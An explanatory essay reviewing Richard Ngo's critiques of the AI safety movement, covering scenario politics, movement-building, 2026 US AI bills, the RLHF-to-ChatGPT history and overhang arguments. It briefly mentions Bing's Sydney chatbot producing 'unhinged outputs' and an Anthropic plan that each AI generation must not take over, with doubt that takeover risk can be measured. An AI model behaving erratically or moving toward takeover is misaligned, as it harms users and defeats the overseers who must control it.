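Some evidence suggests that such scenarios affect how politicians think. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* says that readers widely took the group's previous scenario as a warning about competition with China, and cites Vice President JD Vance, who had read it and did not know whether the United States could pause. But companies have promoted the race too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day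 ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president "America Must Win the AI War". It would be hard to separate the safety advocates' influence from that of people with much more money.

Ngo's history is also open to dispute. As evidence that domestic issues usually matter more than foreign rivals, he cited American conflicts over civil rights and the Vietnam War. A reader asked whether Vietnam was a domestic issue, a fair question given that the United States fought there to contain communism. Another critic pointed out that the superpowers signed a treaty in 1963 only after the largest bomb test ever and the Cuban missile crisis. Starting with domestic regulation was considered for the scenario, but it was thought to be worse at dealing with secret projects, and the pressure to race might have made it politically impossible. Ngo disputes the last point.

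Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticizes Plan A from the other side, as much too hopeful. *AI 2040* itself gives the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and puts the chance that the deal would break down or be badly weakened in its first decade at about 48 percent. Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The same objection applies to Ngo's alternative, which also needs governments to restrain themselves, and with less verification.

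### The case for holding power

One commenter on the 2024 post agreed that legitimacy and competence were good aims but doubted that either would help much. Few people both understand the danger and have the other qualities needed to act on it in time, the commenter argued, so such people have to hold power. Ngo replied that mistaken estimates of doom had forced the commenter into this position. He wrote that the position feels from the inside like a proportionate response to an emergency but looks from the outside like a bias, and that human minds are especially prone to biases that lead to power-seeking.

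The commenter did not accept the diagnosis. They said their own biases pushed them away from seeking power, and that they wanted any gain in power to come with limits on its use. They found "trust me, it'll be clear later" as suspicious as Ngo did. They also argued that he couldn't settle the matter by citing past cases of people exaggerating a danger, because deciding whether those cases resemble AI takes the same kind of judgment he distrusted in others.

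Noosphere89, commenting on Ngo's talk, agreed that the movement had been too unwilling to make plans that depend on cooperation, but did not believe that AI safety is on the same team as the rest of humanity, and thought that EA should be ready to win power struggles over AI. The commenter argued that if AI systems begin to improve AI software very quickly, institutions may not keep up, and AI safety may not become mainstream in time. Restricting open models, or even centralizing AI development, might then be necessary for survival.

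A third reply came in September 2026, a month after Ngo's retrospectives. Its author agreed with him that the movement had been politically naive but thought he was repeating the mistake, because better norms have little effect on their own when governments and investors are spending on the scale of a civilization. The author proposed dividing the movement into intellectual, political and financial arms. Its members would learn from people who have dealt with catastrophic risk in nuclear power, biotechnology and finance, and would persuade officials and executives to adopt workable rules. The author wrote that even a regulator partly captured by industry has more influence than a polite blog post. The proposal gives the intellectual arm authority over the other two but doesn't explain how it would keep that authority, which is a weakness because people who control money and access seldom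 take orders from those who don't.

All these disagreements depend on estimates of how much time is left and whether others will respond sensibly once they see the danger. In his criticism of *AI 2040*, Ngo guessed that in 10 to 20 years control over AI would matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does today. He based this partly on the gap between AI systems' test scores and their effects on the world so far. One of the scenario's authors answered that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than the group predicted, and that companies were already using AI to speed up AI research, which was probably the most important effect.

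If Ngo is right about how much time remains, officials can watch AI improve and change their minds, and a movement with a good reputation will be able to help them. If only a couple of years remain, officials may not learn fast enough. But so little time would also hurt those seeking power, because a small movement needs years to win a struggle against companies and states. The case for seeking power is strongest if there is enough time to gain it but others would still respond badly to AI.

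### A popular movement and the money behind it

Some advocates want to gain power by bringing more people into the movement. Transformer reports that a march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money unless it allies itself with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers. He blames all of these problems on a handful of executives and investors who answer to nobody. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* makes a similar case for a coalition against concentrated power, built in unions, churches and town halls. Such a coalition comes close to Ngo's idea of legitimacy, but its supporters also want it to win fights.

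In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues against building a popular movement. He says such movements need simple, lasting demands, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have nothing workable to ask for today. More popular causes could also take over the movement, and its worst behavior would discredit the experts. Leicht also fears losing existing support. Earlier in 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposed freeze on state AI laws, partly because the public opposition looked genuine. If funders manufacture protests, officials may dismiss the real ones too. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as young people or artists.

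John Sherman, who runs a network that explains AI risk to the public, was furious and told Leicht that no small group in San Francisco has the right to decide who gets to know about a danger to everyone's children. Leicht replied that he welcomed democratic engagement and opposed only strategic efforts to build it. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, since most successful movements have had organizers and donors.

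By mid-2026 money had become the more urgent question, because employees of AI companies expected to grow rich when the companies went public. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a Democratic congressional primary in New York in which rival groups spent heavily for and against the safety advocate Alex Bores. Bores lost to the early favorite despite some $19 million spent on his behalf. Leicht concludes that narrow, visible spending provokes an equal reaction, so that opponents can stop it for a fraction of the cost, and that the fight scares other politicians away from AI.

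That is close to Ngo's theory of defence mechanisms, and the election is better documented than most of Ngo's own examples. But Leicht concludes that AI safety needs many separate organizations with different politics, so that opponents have no single target. He calls for "an AI safety PAC in every backyard" (a PAC is a committee that raises money for elections). Ngo had warned in 2024 that people who think they can avoid the backlash by being cleverer are mostly deluding themselves. Leicht accepts that readers may find his plan undemocratic and says that the money is coming anyway.

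*The Flood* also shows how a broad coalition can make compromise harder. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had drafted a bill that would have turned the most ambitious state AI laws into federal law and, in exchange, overridden many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan that ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht explains that these groups were betting on a better offer later. Their allies, including unions and child safety groups, would never have given up state laws for narrow safety gains.

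### What late 2026 suggests

In 2024 Ngo predicted that growing AI capabilities would worry more and more people enough to join the safety coalition. He also expected governments, the public and even AI companies to want regulation within a few years, unless the proposals became toxic first. The news reports from autumn 2026 do not discuss these forecasts, so any comparison between the two is an inference.

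*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower progress. But according to Transformer, extinction ranks last among people's worries about AI, so people may support AI safety for reasons the movement does not share.

President Trump fits them less well. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner (October 2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*. By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*. But on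 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg (November 2026) in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*. He had softened his tone but produced no policy, and he still judged safety measures by how they affected the race with China. This should discourage anyone who relies on leaders to respond sensibly once they notice the danger.

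Congress moved further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One is a revised bill from Trahan, whom the advertisements had targeted a few months earlier. The safety groups could take this as a sign that waiting had worked, although her new bill sets no binding federal safety standards and there is no evidence that the advertisements changed her mind. The groups' allies also came mostly from one party. Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the second proposal, are Democrats, and the third, the SAFE AI Act, had a single Republican backer.

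Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This appears to be the kind of veto that Ngo thought insufficient in 2024, though whether it would meet his standard depends on who could overrule the regulator. By contrast, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that the company promised to rewrite.

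A court is the kind of check a constitution provides, but here it would have protected the companies from the regulator. Ngo's principle therefore needs to specify how strong each check should be and whom it should restrain. The reaction to the leak does not clearly support his theory of backlash either. A powerful company had tried to shape the law in private and met resistance, as he would predict, but the critics mainly objected that the bill would control AI too little.

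The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the more worried advocates want because it would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. That is soon enough to matter on Ngo's timetable, but some of his critics expect the decisive events to happen before then.

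## The charge that the movement advanced what it feared

Ngo came to accuse the AI safety movement of helping to bring about what it was founded to prevent. Resistance from outsiders can explain why a movement fails, but not how it could have this effect. He arrived at the charge by considering environmentalism.

### Environmentalism and the "activist's curse"

In his 2024 talk, Ngo cited environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power, which produces very little carbon dioxide, and to golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. The rice is the weaker example because feeding children was never the movement's purpose. Campaigners who delayed it may have harmed malnourished children, but as a bad side effect of pursuing other goals. Campaigners who wanted lower emissions but blocked reactors may well have worked against their own aim, though many early opponents of reactors were worried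 about accidents, waste and weapons, not the climate.

In threads on X in 2025, Ngo used the term "perverse pessimization" for cases where an organization nominally devoted to some goal ends up causing the opposite. He thought activist groups were especially prone to it, called this "the activist's curse", and listed twelve ways it can happen. His examples included communism, which promised to free people from a small ruling class and gave them a more tyrannical one, and AI safety, because companies now racing to build AGI came out of the community that warned against such a race.

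A reply posted in October 2025, *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, argued that none of this needs a special name. Activists take on problems that powerful forces cause, and often those forces win. Onlookers then blame the activists because they were close to the disaster. Sometimes activists make one mistake big enough to cancel their good work, and sometimes opportunists borrow their cause, as when people who have never thought about the environment cite it to oppose building next door. The critic also doubted that environmentalists deserve all the blame for the state of nuclear power, since Britain struggles to build reservoirs and housing even where environmentalism isn't the obstacle.

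The critic mainly objected that Ngo compared real movements with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes. A group fighting an oil refinery on a wetland has to choose its allies without knowing how many it will need. It might recruit people who care about carbon, people who like the countryside and people who hate all big companies, then find the countryside lovers opposing a solar farm it supports. The critic thought it fairer to compare a movement with whatever would have taken its place, and that AI safety had done well by that measure, because without it the field would have been left to enthusiasts who hardly noticed the risk. The critic also worried that the new word would let people who had not taken part feel wiser than those who had tried and failed.

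Ngo agreed that the concept could demoralize people. He had made the same complaint about "Moloch", the writer Scott Alexander's name for failures of coordination. He thought people who used that term were judging the real world against one with perfect coordination. The critic then offered a version both could nearly accept, which was that activists work among adversaries, where a small error does much more damage than elsewhere. Ngo called this closer to his view but denied that activism was special. He expected law firms to undermine respect for the law quite often, and thought this surprised people less only because they take law firms less at face value. He wanted people to tell each other to be virtuous rather than to stop pessimizing. He said that if he failed to specify the mechanisms more precisely, that should count significantly against the idea.

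The version about adversaries explains why mistakes are damaging, but not why they should push a movement towards the opposite of its goal. Another commenter thought that pressures away from the truth are seldom stronger than the pressure towards it, and concluded that movements that backfired had mostly been unlucky. To answer this, Ngo needed a case in which the same kind of error recurred, and in August 2026 he offered one from his own workplaces.

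### From human feedback to ChatGPT

In the August posts, Ngo says that the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities but mostly did the reverse, and that parts of it gained a lot of power along the way. One of his examples is a 2017 grant in which Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. The grant was 3 percent of the $1 billion that donors had pledged, but they gave only $133 million, according to a TechCrunch report that Ngo cites, so it made up more than a fifth of all the charitable money OpenAI ever received. MIRI, which had been warning about AGI for years, got $3.75 million. Ngo calls the error "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people decide that something will happen anyway, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and become a major cause of it.

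The second post, *What just happened?*, traces the error through the research. Around 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Christiano's was to combine many imitations of a human into one capable agent, reasoning that if imitating a person is safe, the combination should be safe too. They went on to do simpler engineering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on people's ratings. Researchers first used RLHF to teach agents simple behaviors in toy environments, then applied it to language models, and gradually developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ngo says that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same.

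The hope of using human feedback also became a reason to build bigger models. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He then led the scaling up to GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 10,000 GPUs. By 2021 his colleague John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting this as alignment work, arguing roughly that a model that can look things up will be more honest. The argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT used much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. Someone who had been on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

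ChatGPT's release drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo doesn't remember how the team justified the release, but he expects they thought someone else would release a similar product if they didn't. He points out that the group most likely to do so was also worried about alignment and reasoning the same way.

Some of them were at DeepMind, whose senior scientists had paid little attention to the first two GPT models. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI believed it would need a body, if only a virtual one. Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued that language was enough. In 2020 he helped start work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and then led the development of Sparrow, which added RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had not expected that to work, and said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." At Anthropic, researchers set out in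 their first paper to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. No such assistant existed yet, so they had to build one before they could align it.

Christiano has defended his work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples of good dialogue. Ngo replies by citing OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, in which human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

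How badly this damages Christiano's defence depends on which GPT-3 the raters saw. OpenAI mentions no extra training in its sentence, but Ngo inserts a note saying that the larger model had been through supervised training. If it had, RLHF beat the method that Christiano says would have been enough. If it was the ordinary GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, the result shows only that some such training matters a great deal, which Christiano already assumes. The researcher Beth Barnes added that the small model was probably overfitted to the raters, because it was trained to please them. Ngo also cites Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he says lacked RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". Hassabis's remark also supports Ngo's case. But Christiano's claim is about how the public and investors would have reacted to a slightly different product,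 which a comparison of ratings can't settle.

The history better supports another of Ngo's claims, that at each step someone had a safety reason for work that also made AI more useful, and the work could go ahead even if that reason was weak. Much of the evidence is Ngo's own memory and what colleagues told him, and the account fits some people less well than others. Christiano, for example, has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

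### The overhang argument

Many people who worried about AI justified speeding it up by pointing to "overhangs". If developers neglect some ingredient of progress, such as money or computing power, they will add a lot of it at once when they realize what it can do, and capabilities will jump before anyone has had time to prepare. It may therefore be safer to use up the easy gains early. Christiano argued along these lines for investing in AI agents built on language models, and said that avoiding RLHF would make later change faster and more abrupt. He also thought it much better for the decisive training runs to cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

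Ngo grants in *What just happened?* that this could be true in a particular case, but he objects that people could pick whichever bottleneck suited them. To defend faster progress in algorithms, they assumed that a shortage of chips would hold AI back later, and to defend more spending, they assumed that something else would. If safety advocates find reasons to speed up every ingredient in turn, no bottleneck will be left. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". He mentions advocates who have worked to get visas for AI researchers and others who considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. Without a real bottleneck, he argues, work done sooner lets people do more later, as one would ordinarily expect.

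Ngo thinks hardware, which looked like the firmest limit, is becoming less of one as investment grows. Investment in AI made up 39 percent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Many in the field, including Christiano by Ngo's account, also now take seriously the possibility that software improvements alone could set off a runaway acceleration. If they are right, everything they justified as reducing a hardware overhang brought that acceleration closer. Ngo doesn't expect the acceleration himself, but he argues that the people who accepted overhang arguments can no longer hold a consistent view.

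Sam Altman is Ngo's plainest example of someone abusing such an argument. In 2022 or 2023, Altman told him that faster progress in algorithms would relieve a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power that was supposed to be the danger. Ngo doesn't establish that Christiano abused his argument, which could be right even though it is easy to abuse. But a community that accepted such arguments and avoided accusing anyone of bad faith had little chance of distinguishing Altman's use of them from Christiano's.

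### Whom to trust with power

Ngo is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power", and that neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable. He adds that the alignment community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he says he can't do reliably. Nor does he object to people who care about alignment becoming powerful, as long as they don't do it under false pretences and have integrity to match their power. He still thinks alignment researchers consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of similar size, and says this is why he tries to hold them to account.

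The conclusion holds whether faster AI turns out to be good or bad, but it requires that the community made AI faster. One commenter asked Ngo how he knew this, since nobody can observe what would have happened without a public effort at alignment. His best answers are Irving's effect on DeepMind and the size of the OpenAI grant. But he also argues in a footnote that Hao is wrong to think large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because she underrates the steady improvement of hardware. If the models were coming anyway, the community brought them forward by an unknown amount.

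Ngo wants individuals to judge for themselves whom to work for, fund and join, and suggests some standards:

- **Choose for more people than yourself.** Others will copy a decision or reason their way to the same one. Someone who kept this in mind would seldom join an unethical company in order to limit its harm. Ngo compares clever arguments about marginal effects to an investor who says that the market is a bubble but promises to sell your shares before it bursts.
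- **Say what would change your mind.** People should state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and admit it when events disprove them. If Amodei had openly discussed an intention that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, Ngo argues, others could have responded when it began to.
- **Sometimes give up money, prestige or power.** MIRI kept its research private by default. Janus, an independent researcher, knew more than a year before most people that models do better when prompted to reason step by step, and as Ngo understands it did not publicize this widely for fear of accelerating AI.

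The post originally contrasted Janus with Amodei, whom Ngo described as unwilling to hold back even a paper on scaling laws, the regular way models improve as they grow. Ngo has since retracted the claim about Amodei's unwillingness because of new evidence, but he still says the paper did a lot to alert academic researchers to AGI. His public correction meets his second standard. It is also a reason for caution about the rest of the post, which often infers people's motives from their actions.

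Ngo also criticizes himself. Rereading an old forum post that criticized the community's closeness to AGI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He was horrified at how "sycophantic" he had been. He faults Christiano for never publicly criticizing OpenAI while working there, and says he did no better himself. When a commenter gave him some credit for resigning, he declined it, saying he left mainly because of the break-up of Miles Brundage's team and could have stayed with less research freedom.

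In 2023, Ngo feared that campaigning for a pause would spoil the community's culture. He now prefers the campaigners to the rest of the movement because they have shown courage, though he doubts that they think clearly enough about which kinds of pause would concentrate power.

### Easier capabilities, Anthropic and MIRI

One reply to the posts explains the movement's results without assuming bad reasoning. According to this reply, capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and telling the world that AGI matters was bound to make some people race for it. If so, a community that made no mistakes might have had much the same results. This accounts well for why capabilities advanced more than alignment, but less well for why safety researchers did so much of the capabilities work themselves, because people who knew how easily their work could speed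 up AI had more reason to avoid it.

Another reader pointed out that many people Ngo hopes to persuade think it is good that Anthropic exists, because it has done alignment research that a different leading developer would not have done and will probably support efforts to pause. Ngo answered that this reasoning can be circular. An altruistic company concludes that it ought to have power, then that the world would suffer if it fell behind, and then that it shouldn't make a significant sacrifice to support a pause. He would feel much better about Anthropic if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team sketched a plan in which each generation of AI must, among other things, not take over. Ngo objected that nobody can measure how close a takeover is, so a company could keep believing its plan was working until the plan failed.

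Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, thought Ngo was too kind to the early movement. MIRI had for years planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, and Dai argued that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for that. When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai cited statements from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction until much later, and what a former employee had said about MIRI's recruiting. Ngo replied that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand intelligent agents and MIRI never got past it.

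That is a fair defence of the plan's effects, but not of the judgment behind it. In the second post, Ngo himself wrote, citing Dai, that MIRI had apparently used its doubts about aligning ordinary AI to justify trying to build AGI. If the people he admires most made that error before there was much money or prestige to gain, later corruption can't be the whole explanation.

### The price of restraint

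Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, accepted more of the criticism but doubted that people could live by Ngo's standards. Early in 2023 his group discussed how to make language models more capable by giving them space to reason and better surrounding software. They wrote none of it up and went back to theory. The group got no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and finding money, though its funding has improved since 2026.

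Kulveit made a similar point about Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo holds up as a model of integrity. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, left on principle and used the resulting attention to warn people. If he had been wiser still, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have noticed him. Ngo's audience also comes partly from his years at DeepMind and OpenAI.

Ngo conceded that his prestige and money from OpenAI should make people more skeptical of him and of the strategies he recommends. He argued that communities that reward people for turning down jobs or holding back discoveries will do better in the long run, even if they stay small. Kulveit thought that most people who keep giving up status and money eventually find reasons to believe they don't have to, so it would be better to change the incentives. Ngo is trying to influence only groups where more integrity is realistic, such as the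 early rationalists around LessWrong, rather than the whole community. But the companies recruit from the whole community, so one small group's restraint may not slow them much.

### Four mistakes that Ngo thinks continue

Ngo says that the movement is repeating its errors and lists four prominent ones, which *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes in full:

- trying to get the US government to take AGI much more seriously
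- doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, above all building AI systems to automate it
- trusting Anthropic too much, as the community once trusted OpenAI
- giving up clear thinking about politics in order to conform

He left the full explanation for the last post in the series, but he has given part of his reason for the first. He thinks politics is so adversarial that most attempts to govern AI are likely to backfire. The only political outcome he considers reliable enough to plan around is justified trust between the main actors, such as rival companies or the United States and China.

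*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* sympathizes with Ngo about research and political conformity, and sees no alternative to trusting Anthropic. It disagrees with him about the government. Elon Musk's xAI once came close to the leading laboratories, so any promise not to race would have to include it or allow for it. California's SB 53 only requires xAI to follow its own safety framework, which the post calls primitive. Anthropic's attempt to lead by example produced weaker commitments at OpenAI and DeepMind and nothing comparable at xAI. Persuading Washington to act is therefore one of the few ways left to restrain such a company. Ngo prefers trust, but it is not obvious how trust would restrain a developer that won't join the others.
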